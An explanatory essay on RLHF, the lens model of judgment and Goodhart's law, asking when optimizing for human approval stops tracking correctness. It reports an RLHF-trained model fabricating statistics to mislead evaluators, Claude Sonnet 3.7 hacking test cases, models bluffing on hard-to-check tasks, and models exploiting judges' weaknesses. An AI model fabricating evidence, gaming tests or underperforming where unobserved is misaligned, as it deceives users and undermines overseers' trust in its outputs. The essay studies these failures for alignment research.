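# When Optimizing for Apparent Correctness Stops Tracking Truth

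## Approval training and the lens model of judgment

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and developers train the language model to score well with that second model. This rewards approval, and whether it also improves accuracy depends on how well raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. For many questions they can't tell directly, so they rely on signs such as detail, confidence and the presence of sources. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1950s using the lens model, which separates how well a sign predicts the truth from how much weight a judge gives it.

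*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this difficulty. A reading-comprehension question asked what effect redirecting funds would have in connection with open-access journals. The correct answer, A, was that it could improve the publications overall. A language model trained with RLHF instead chose B, that it would bring publishers more money. The model supported B with fabricated quotations from the literature, including a 2006 study that put the gains at $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American one, and a 2008 estimate for Australia, given to a hundredth of a percent of GDP. An evaluator with three minutes to decide accepted the answer, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

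Carelessness is a poor explanation. The researchers had recruited native English speakers with experience in this kind of reading, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students. They paid them $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The source passages in this set of questions averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a lot to check in three minutes. Even genuine figures of this sort would not have settled the question, because they concern national economies rather than publishers' income. Noticing that takes some thought about what the evidence is supposed to support, whereas names, dates and dollar amounts are visible at a glance. Before RLHF, the same model had picked the same wrong option, with a loose argument that contained no figures.

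### How approval becomes a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. The recipe starts from a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token. Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with gambling law, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Developers therefore first fine-tune the base model, still by next-token prediction, on carefully prepared questions with good answers until it behaves like an assistant.

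They then need a measure of quality, and for most requests nobody can write one as a formula, so they collect comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers before training. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the preferred answer is often only better than the other one, perhaps clearer or less wrong. A comparison can go into the training data even when both answers are false.

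From these comparisons the developers train a reward model. Usually they take the instruction-tuned language model from the previous step and alter it so that it outputs a single number for any answer it reads. The common training rule, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, ties those numbers to the raters' choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

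and training adjusts the scores until the choices that the raters actually made come out as likely as possible. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point gives A a chance of about 73 percent, a lead of three points about 95 percent. Since only the difference between scores enters the formula, the scale has no level above which an answer counts as correct.

In the last step the language model, which researchers at this stage call the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. The developers repeat this many times. The quantity they try to maximize usually has the form

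average reward − β · KL(policy, starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model it started from, and β sets the price of moving. Developers add this penalty because the reward signal is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective", and a policy that pursues it without restraint tends to drift into answers that score well and are no good.

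Direct preference optimization, a variant published in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Many teams also use language models to generate some of the comparisons, since human ones are slow and expensive to collect. Developers now also train with verifiable rewards, which depend on a program's check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct, instead of anyone's approval. Lambert describes preference training as largely affecting style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability, and credits verifiable rewards with the larger gains on tasks that a program can check. The division is less clear in practice, because a rater who compares two answers gives a single verdict on style and substance, and no program can check the answers to many of the questions people ask an assistant.

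### Correctness, approval and reward

Talk of "good answers" easily runs together three quantities that Wen and colleagues keep apart.

Correctness, which the researchers write as R*, is whether an answer is right. For the reading questions, groups of three to five people had settled the right option without a time limit. In the second task, which used programming problems, a program had to pass every test in a suite that averaged 34 tests. Approval is the verdict of a person under ordinary limits, which in these experiments meant three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. The evaluators stated how confident they were that the answer was right, and the researchers counted anything above 50 percent as approval. Reward is an automatic prediction of approval. It is the only one of the three that affects the model during training, because checking correctness or collecting fresh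 human verdicts for every answer would be too expensive.

The programming task gives a rough measure of how closely human approval follows simple cues and how closely it follows correctness. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues watched how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote on average 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the suite. This rule predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. The correlation between one evaluator and another was not far above the rule's, at 0.63.

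More comparisons or a larger reward model can bring reward closer to approval, but they don't reduce the gap between approval and correctness. A reward model that predicted every verdict perfectly would still have rewarded the invented statistics on open access, because the judges accepted them. Measuring and explaining that gap requires studying the judges.

### Brunswik's lens

Egon Brunswik, who worked in Vienna and later at Berkeley, developed the lens model to study perception. A person estimating the size of a distant object has no direct access to its size and must rely on cues such as the retinal image, color and clarity, each of which goes with the true size only some of the time. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues note in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that the idea came from Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, who sketched it in private notebooks, and that Brunswik added the concern with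 experiment and measurement. The model is named for its diagram, in which lines fan out from the hidden object to a row of cues and converge again on the judgment, like light rays passing through a lens.

Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception to expert judgment in 1955. In the study that Kaufmann and colleagues use as their example, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond also had the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, and the median correlation between a clinician's estimates and those scores was 0.47. He could also examine how each feature related to measured IQ and, separately, to the clinicians' estimates.

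In the lens model, a cue's validity is how strongly it is associated with the truth (Brunswik called this ecological validity). Cue utilization is how much weight the judge gives the cue, which researchers estimate from a series of verdicts rather than from what the judge reports about them. Achievement is the correlation between verdicts and truth. A cue's validity depends on the set of cases. A bibliography may be a good sign of quality among journal articles but worthless among texts whose authors make up their references.

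In the open-access case, the judge is the evaluator and the hidden truth is whether option B is right. The cues include the statistics, the quotation format, the confident tone and the fit between the evidence and the claim. The evaluator gave heavy weight to the statistics, which had no connection with the truth in this answer. The fit between the evidence and the claim would have been a better guide, but it takes longer to assess.

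Researchers have begun to apply the lens model to language models. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) represents a judgment as a weighted sum of cues to compare the weights that organizations and language models apply to the same decisions. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studies language models as judges, using Brunswik's distinction between two ways any judge, human or not, can go wrong. The material may offer no valid cues, or the judge may ignore or misread the valid cues it does offer. For instance, people who try to spot AI-written text tend to treat first-person pronouns and references to personal experience as signs of a human author, which sounds plausible but does not work. Researchers can infer a human judge's use of cues only from the verdicts, but with a language model they can also inspect the internal states that produce the verdict.

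### The equation

The lens model acquired its mathematical form in 1964, when several researchers, Tucker among them, expressed it through regression. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the standard version. Let X1 to Xk be the cues. The truth, Ye, is a weighted sum of the cues plus whatever they leave unexplained:

Ye = βe1·X1 + βe2·X2 + … + βek·Xk + εe

and so is the judgment, Ys, with weights of its own:

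Ys = βs1·X1 + βs2·X2 + … + βsk·Xk + εs

The subscript e stands for the environment and s for the subject, or judge. The first set of weights describes how the cues relate to the truth in the cases at hand, and the second describes how the judge combines them. A cue's weight can differ from its validity, which is its correlation with the truth. If long answers also tend to be confident, length and confidence may both correlate with the truth, but one may take most of the weight in the regression because the other adds little to it.

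Achievement, ra, then breaks down as follows:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Re is environmental predictability, the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues. It limits how accurate anyone can be by adding up these cues. Rs is the corresponding correlation for the judge, between the actual verdicts and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It measures consistency, so it is close to 1 for a judge who applies the same weights to every case and lower if the judge gives different verdicts on identical cases. G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It equals 1 when the judge's weights are proportional to the best ones and falls as the judge gives more weight to the wrong cues. C is the correlation between the two error terms. It measures agreement between judge and truth that the weighted sums do not explain, for instance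 because the judge noticed something the researcher did not list or combined cues in a way that a sum cannot express.

The equation is an identity, not a theory of how people think. By construction, least-squares regression errors are uncorrelated with the cues, so the covariance between truth and judgment is the covariance of the two weighted sums plus the covariance of the two errors. When all variables are in standard units, the weighted sums have standard deviations Re and Rs, and the errors have √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). Multiplying each pair of standard deviations by its correlation, G for the sums and C for the errors, gives the equation's two terms.

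In an invented example, raters see two uncorrelated cues: whether the cited evidence really appears in the source, and how detailed the answer is. Evidence correlates 0.6 with correctness, and detail doesn't correlate with it at all. The raters' verdicts correlate 0.3 with evidence and 0.6 with detail. Re is then 0.6, Rs is √(0.3² + 0.6²), or 0.67, and G is 0.45. If C is zero, achievement is 0.45 × 0.6 × 0.67, or 0.18. Raters who weighted the same two cues properly and applied them with perfect consistency would have achieved 0.6. These raters do slightly better than chance, but most of the variation in their verdicts that the cues explain comes from detail, which is unrelated to correctness.

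Achievement (ra) is a correlation, so general leniency does not affect it. If a rater adds ten points to every score, ra stays the same, although more wrong answers now score high enough to be accepted. Laubrock addresses this by adding signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to discriminate from the threshold at which the judge says yes. For the same reason, studies of approval training often report the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, alongside any measure of agreement.

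### How well people judge

Karelaia and Hogarth collected the lens model studies from 1954 to 2006, keeping only those that measured the truth as well as the judgments and analyzed judges individually. Their 2007 preprint covers 259 task environments from 78 papers, with an average of 19 judges per environment and 88 judgments per judge, and almost 320,000 judgments in all. *Determinants of linear judgment* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2008), the published version, counts 249 environments from 86 papers and reports the same main conclusions. The means below come from the preprint.

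| Environments | Number | ra | G | Re | Rs | C | G·Re |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Two cues | 69 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Three cues | 90 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| More than three cues | 97 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Novice judges | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
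| Expert judges | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| No chance to learn | 67 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Chance to learn | 186 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

A mean achievement of 0.55 is respectable but well short of the 0.79 that the cues would have allowed. Imperfect weights and inconsistency contribute about equally to the shortfall. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators' verdicts on computer programs correlated 0.49 with correctness, a little below this average.

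Matching (G) drops when there are more cues to weigh. Mean G was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three, while consistency (Rs) hardly changed. This is discouraging for rating long answers, which offer dozens of cues at once. After controlling for task difficulty, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at matching their weights to the environment. Good judges differed from bad ones mostly in whether they relied on the right cues. Across all environments, achievement correlated more strongly with G (0.77) than with Rs (0.52) or task predictability (0.40).

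They can learn to do so, and the kind of feedback matters. The studies compared outcome feedback (the right answer after each judgment), cognitive feedback (information about the judge's own weights) and task information (how the cues really relate to the truth). Only task information had a reliable effect in the regressions. Judges who received it raised the product of matching and consistency by 0.35 on average, against 0.28 for judges with no feedback and 0.17 for those who learned only the outcomes. The raw averages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the groups started from different levels and those who start low have more room to improve. Still, outcome feedback helped surprisingly little, given that judges received it after every judgment. A single outcome does not show which of several cues misled the judge. For people who rate a model's answers, the equivalent of task information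 would be figures on how often confident or heavily referenced answers are wrong.

The exact numbers call for some caution. Most of the environments (208) were laboratory tasks, and most of these used cues that were unrelated to one another. All the field studies had correlated cues, as real answers do. Karelaia and Hogarth worked with averages for each environment because few papers gave results for individual judges. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also argues that earlier syntheses of this literature did not properly correct for measurement error or for the effect of splitting graded quantities into two classes. The second problem applies directly to the rating of answers, where both the truth and the verdict are often recorded as yes or no.

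### Replacing the judge with a model

If inconsistency makes a judge less accurate, one remedy is to remove it. A researcher records the judge's verdicts on many cases, fits a regression that predicts them from the cues, and then uses the regression in place of the judge. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. The regression applies the judge's way of weighing the cues consistently, but its only information about the truth comes from the judge's verdicts.

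The lens model equation gives the accuracy of a regression model of a person's judgments. The model applies its weights identically every time, so Rs becomes 1, the second term disappears, and achievement reduces to G·Re. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, this product averaged 0.64, against 0.55 for the judges themselves, so a model of a person tends to judge better than the person. The model loses whatever C contributed, and it is more accurate only when the gain in consistency outweighs that loss. Its advantage was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. Experts also had the highest C in the table, which suggests that they were using information the linear models missed. All these values come from existing data, and Karelaia and Hogarth say that a real test would apply the fitted model to new cases.

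Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, re-examined the question using studies that more closely resembled real decisions. They excluded studies in which judges received feedback, because people outside the laboratory seldom get any. The models again outperformed the judges overall, more clearly when accuracy was measured against an objective outcome than against a test score or another person's opinion. On individual tasks, the difference could be large in either direction. When students predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale from interviews, the model's correlation with the truth exceeded theirs by 0.73. In one study of clinicians who judged IQ from inkblot records, the model's correlation was as much as 0.17 lower than the clinicians'.

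Kaufmann and Wittmann also distinguish bootstrapping from a similar method they call an ecological model. This is a formula fitted to past outcomes, for example by relating symptoms to later confirmed diagnoses, without using the doctor's opinion. It approximates the best weights for the cues, so its ceiling is Re. The ceiling of a bootstrapped judge is G·Re, which is lower whenever the judge's weights are wrong.

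A reward model trained on human preferences is a bootstrapped judge, because its developers fit it to people's verdicts rather than to outcomes and then use it in place of those people. The resemblance is not exact. A reward model is a neural network that reads the whole answer without a preset list of cues, so it can pick up combinations that a linear formula would miss. It also learns from comparisons pooled across many raters, whereas Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies of pooled judgments, so we shouldn't expect the figure of 0.64 to apply. The logic of bootstrapping still does, and part of it favors RLHF. Because a reward model averages out raters' fatigue, distraction and quirks, it may well judge ordinary answers more accurately than the typical rater who helped to train it.

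Averaging cannot remove an error that the raters share. Lambert lists several that are common enough in preference data to pass into the finished model: raters favor long answers and certain formats, tend to decide on the strength of an answer's opening, and like answers that agree with the person asking. These errors lower G in the equation, and bootstrapping does not change G. The raters in the invented example above had an achievement of 0.18. A perfect model of them would reach 0.27, while the best use of the same two cues would reach 0.6. The model would also give detail twice the weight of evidence in every answer it scored, including the new kinds of answer that the policy starts to produce once training rewards them.

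## The view that approval tracks truth when judges can check the answer

Raters give too much weight to length and detail when they have no better evidence. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, think the resulting errors are manageable because judges can often check the answer. In lens model terms, a check gives the judge a cue whose validity is close to 1, such as whether a program runs or whether a quotation appears in its source. A judge who relies mostly on that cue will be accurate whatever the answer's tone or length, and training for approval will then reward correct answers.

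### Checking an answer and producing one

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic, makes the main argument for this view in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He writes that evaluation is easier than generation, and calls this "a very general principle that holds across many domains". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he made the slightly more cautious claim that it holds "for a lot of tasks that we care about". If he is right, a rater can reward work that the rater could not have done. Someone who can't write a program can still prefer a working program to a broken one, and training on such preferences can make the model a better programmer than that person.

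The clearest cases are mathematical. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 4,294,967,297 is 641 times 6,700,417, but Fermat thought the number was prime, and it took Euler to find the factors. Leike points to the large class of problems known as NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

Leike finds the same asymmetry in ordinary life. Football spectators can see who is winning, though few of them could play at that level. Shoppers can compare two smartphones, including how nice they are to hold, without knowing how to build one. Employers spend far less time assessing work than their staff spend doing it. Leike argues that if those assessments were no better than chance, companies that skipped them should be outcompeting the ones that didn't.

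Leike's most specific figures come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A paper takes upwards of 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers might spend three hours each on it. Yet committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time, and agreed 94 percent of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the submissions, roughly the usual rate, would still agree 62.5 percent of the time, mostly on rejections. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, which could be a poor one. Leike words his claim carefully, saying the principle seems to hold at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, a task defined by approval.

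Leike also lists exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a string of binary data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Nutritional supplements often lack the benefits or even the ingredients their makers claim, because buyers would need a laboratory to find out. Code is usually easy to check by running it, but if it might be malicious, the reviewer has to read it first, and Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

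In most of the good cases, unlike the bad ones, the judge can get evidence that the producer doesn't control. The scoreboard and the phone's battery provide such evidence, while a supplement's label does not. Even when checking is easier than the original work, it may still be too hard for the judge. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors suffice for any map, until one of them found the mistake. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had three minutes to check an answer.

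Researchers disagree most about tasks with no agreed test of success. Leike is mainly interested in having AI systems do alignment research that people then evaluate. He argues that if such research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, even a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, reply in effect that evaluating AI research differs from evaluating human research. Much alignment research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and where human judgment is systematically flawed. AI systems are likely to make errors that don't resemble human ones, and may offer arguments that people cannot evaluate. Scientists' experience of reviewing each other's work is therefore a poor guide to how well they would review an AI system's.

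Leike has since conceded part of this in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He writes that people can still read and understand what models produce, and that many current methods will not work the same way once people can't. His team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks" and made little progress. He remains optimistic, partly because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment research, and partly because he expects people to be able to follow the work of an AI researcher of roughly human ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for training in general. Where no program can check the result, as with creative writing, open-ended questions and long sequences of actions, the scores developers use remain proxies for what they want.

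In RLHF, a rater may open the source and find that a quotation is missing from it, but a standard reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. It can learn that the rater rejected this answer, but it can't check the next one against its source. Easy checking by people therefore helps most when the reward model also has the relevant evidence, or when developers keep collecting human verdicts on new answers from the model being trained.

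### Truth as the cheapest way to look right

Checking can have an effect even when the judge doesn't check everything. An invented answer has to match the evidence everywhere the judge might look, which a correct answer already does. Similarly, a company that wants buyers to believe its chip is fast will usually end up making a fast chip, because buyers can run their own programs on it and a slow chip that passes for a fast one would be harder to design.

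None of this requires the model to plan. Training strengthens answers that score well, and how easily it reaches a given way of winning approval depends on what the model already does. When a model already has the information to answer correctly, giving the right answer takes only a small change, and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model favors small changes.

A simple calculation shows how far the argument goes. Suppose a judge catches each invented detail with probability q, independently of the others, and rejects any answer in which one turns up. An answer with k invented details then survives with probability

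(1 − q)^k

If q is 0.3, an answer with five invented details passes the judge 17 percent of the time, so correct answers, which the judge nearly always accepts, have a large advantage. If q is only 0.05, the invented answer passes 77 percent of the time. Correct answers still do better, so a model that can find them should learn to give them. A model that can't find them must either invent something or admit that it doesn't know, and inventing earns approval more often unless judges approve of such admissions more than 77 percent of the time. In the open-access example, the evaluator caught none of the invented figures.

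Current systems show signs of this limit. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes models that "seem to barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check, mainly conceptual work and writing, and that often seem to be bluffing. This is one researcher's impression from using the models, and the post does not attribute the behavior to a single cause. Still, the behavior is what one would expect if models get no reward for effort that judges can't detect.

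Automatic checks don't always make a correct answer the easiest way to win approval either. Leike lists among the worrying signs in models from early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases", which means getting code past its tests without solving the problem. A test suite covers only some of what a correct program must do, and special-casing the tested inputs can be easier than writing the program. Leike reports that by late 2025 fairly simple changes to training had made models much better behaved overall. The argument that being correct is the easiest way to win approval therefore depends on how good the check is and on what else developers reward.

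### Fluency as evidence of truth

Even a judge who checks nothing may have some reason to trust appearances. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in a statement processing fluency, and they have repeatedly found that fluent statements seem truer. People are more inclined to believe a statement they have heard before, even if they don't remember hearing it. In one experiment, participants judged sentences such as "Osorno is in Chile" true more often when the text contrasted strongly with its background. In another, "Birds of a feather flock together" seemed truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

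Researchers have often treated this as a bias. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that it can be a sound way to judge. In Brunswik's terms, they ask about the validity of a cue: how likely is a statement to be true, given that it feels fluent? By Bayes' theorem,

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) · P(true) / [P(fluent | true) · P(true) + P(fluent | false) · P(false)]

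They apply this only to statements a person has met before, and at first assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. The fluency terms then cancel, and the probability that a fluent statement is true equals P(true), the share of true statements among those the person has met. If that share is above one half, believing what feels fluent beats guessing. In their illustration, 90 percent of the fluent statements are true and people accept 60 percent of them, close to the rate in an earlier experiment. These people would be right 58 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). Someone who accepted every fluent statement would be right 90 percent of the time.

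In this version of the argument, fluency does not help the judge tell true familiar statements from false ones, and the judge relies entirely on most of them being true. Fluency becomes informative only if true statements are fluent more often than false ones. Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons to expect that. First, there is one correct figure for the present height of the Great Pyramid and any number of wrong ones, so people should meet the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. Second, true statements are consistent with one another, and people process coherent material more easily. Suppose that 70 percent of the statements a person meets are true, and that 60 percent of the true ones but only 30 percent of the false ones feel fluent. A fluent statement then has an 82 percent chance of being true.

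Later experiments give this only partial support. *Truth feels easy* found, in five experiments with 712 participants, that statements people knew to be true felt easier to read than statements they knew to be false. The difference disappeared when participants didn't know which statements were true. Ease of reading matched what participants believed, so raters who don't already know the answer can't rely on the correct one feeling easier to read.

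The argument also depends on where the statements come from. Reber and Unkelbach expect most of them to be true because speakers generally say what they believe, and they make an exception for advertising and political campaigns, where people repeat falsehoods because repetition persuades. Training a model for fluency weakens several of their premises:

- **Honest speakers.** Training selects wording for its effect on the judge, much as an advertiser does. The model may still be right most of the time, in which case believing it remains better than guessing.
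- **A difference in fluency.** The model can phrase a false answer as smoothly as a true one. If every statement in the invented case became fluent, the chance that a fluent statement is true would fall from 82 percent to 70, although no statement had changed from true to false.
- **Scattered errors.** The one correct figure stands out because different people get it wrong in different ways. A model that gives the same wrong figure to a million users makes it as familiar as a fact.
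- **Familiar statements.** Reber and Unkelbach say that their analysis does not cover statements a person meets for the first time, and models produce a great many of those.

A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's article showed how much the share of statements that are true matters. If only one in a thousand possible statements is true, and a third of the true ones but only one in a thousand of the false ones are fluent, then a quarter of fluent statements are true. Reber and Unkelbach reply that people meet only a small selection of all possible statements and that most of those are true, but a rater's selection comes from the model being trained.

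People can learn to trust fluency less if they find that it misleads them. In an experiment by Unkelbach that the article describes, participants first saw statements they knew to be true or false, and all the easy-to-read ones were false. Afterwards they tended to disbelieve fluent statements, even when repetition, not legibility, made them fluent. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also supports the view that people's experience of their surroundings shapes how they interpret familiarity. Raters could presumably learn to distrust polish in the same way, but they would have to find out which polished answers were wrong.

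### What the view predicts

If these arguments are right, approval and accuracy should rise together when the model has the information it needs to answer correctly and the judge has what is needed to check the answer. Correct answers should then earn more approval than wrong ones, and training should make them more common. Wen and colleagues' experiment is a weak test of this because their evaluators had so little time. A later repeat with full information is a better test.

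If the model has the information but the judge doesn't, a correct answer and a convincing wrong one earn the same reward. Approval can keep rising as the model's presentation improves, even if its accuracy doesn't. If the judge has the information but the model doesn't, training can't easily supply it, because a score rates the model's answer without giving the correct one. A careful judge would then withhold approval, so approval and accuracy would both stop rising. A hurried judge would still reward better presentation, so approval would again rise faster than accuracy. Leike himself wrote in 2022 that models would at some point "learn to fool our human evaluators", and that an imperfect measure can still be worth optimizing for a while.

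## The view that optimization makes any imperfect judge reward appearance

Leike allowed that an imperfect measure is worth optimizing only for a while. Many alignment researchers expect optimization beyond that point to go badly for any judge who makes mistakes. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and as optimization continues, more of what it reinforces will be answers the judge mistakenly scored highly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, apply this to language models. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and an invented argument can earn the same score, and the invented argument is easier to produce. This contradicts the previous view, which held that truth was the easiest way to look right.

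### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This reasoning is known as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

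Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. Suppose a rater scores a hundred answers and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. The winner is probably a good answer, but chance probably also raised its score, so on average it will be worse than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this. It is also the mildest variant, because higher scores still go with better answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can use Bayes' theorem to discount them. Discounting makes expectations more realistic, but it changes which answer wins only if the rater judges some answers more reliably than others.

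Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. Among answers with up to five references, those with more references may well be more accurate, but we can infer little from that about an answer with forty. The relationship may curve outside the observed range, or a different process may produce the extreme cases, such as when a model runs out of real references and starts making them up. The change can be sudden, which makes this variant harder to anticipate than noise.

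In causal Goodhart, a cue correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Tidy headings may work the same way, since careful writers tend to use them but a model can learn to add them without writing more carefully.

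Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. In the standard, possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a student might cite real but irrelevant papers to a grader who only checks that the papers exist. A language model in training fits this category less clearly, since it need not have any aims, but a model capable enough to recognize the judge's weaknesses could deliberately look for answers that exploit them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* does not cover that possibility, because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies.

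### Why a high score selects for error

The mathematical treatments start from one equation:

M = G + ξ

M is the measure, such as a judge's score. G is the goal, here the true quality of the answer (not the lens model's matching index). ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between the two, or the judge's error.

An answer can reach a high M through high quality, a large error in its favor, or some of each. If the error is unrelated to quality, answers with high scores will therefore be above average in both. When both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the split is simple. Measured from their averages,

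average G at score m = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

and the rest of m is error. The fraction equals the square of the correlation between M and G, which the lens model calls achievement. Karelaia and Hogarth's average achievement was 0.55, which gives a fraction of 0.30. For such a judge, of every ten points by which a score beats the average, three reflect quality and seven are error.

The three points are still a real gain, and in this case the gain keeps growing no matter how strict the selection becomes. Selection can do harm only if the errors follow a different pattern.

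### How the tails decide the outcome

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines what happens to the remaining answers as selection tightens. The outcome depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare very fast in a normal distribution, but in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law, they do so more slowly than any exponential curve, so a single extreme value can dwarf all the others.

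With normal errors and a normal goal, the correlation between score and goal among the selected answers shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the goal improves and then levels off, after which further selection neither helps nor hurts. With power-law errors, the goal rises, then falls, and finally returns to where it was before any selection. If goal and error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. The score tracks the goal almost perfectly among the top-scoring answers if the goal's tail is heavier, but the correlation there becomes negative if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier.

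Among high-scoring answers, score and quality can be negatively correlated even when the judge's errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose a good answer and a poor one both score above 100. The poor one needed a larger error to get there. If errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it, so poor answers that score above 100 tend to do so by a wider margin.

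If answers are either right or wrong, we can model the judge's score as a random error plus one point for a right answer. With normally distributed errors, that point matters more as the passing score rises, until almost every answer that passes is right. With exponential errors, the advantage of being right stays constant. With power-law errors, one point becomes negligible compared with the errors needed to pass, and the share of right answers among those that pass falls back to what it was before selection.

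El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how good a measure must be when errors have thick tails. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, keeping less than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. None of the group averages in Karelaia and Hogarth's data exceeds 0.63.

Unlike simple selection, RLHF penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this KL penalty may not protect against errors in the reward when those errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while their true value is no higher than that model's.

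Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A policy that exploits errors above 1,000 in one answer out of a hundred raises the average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that exploits errors above 100,000 in one answer out of ten thousand also gains at least 10 points, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0024. The KL penalty therefore restrains rarer, more extreme exploits less. With a light tail, where the chance of an error larger than t is e^−t, both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10.

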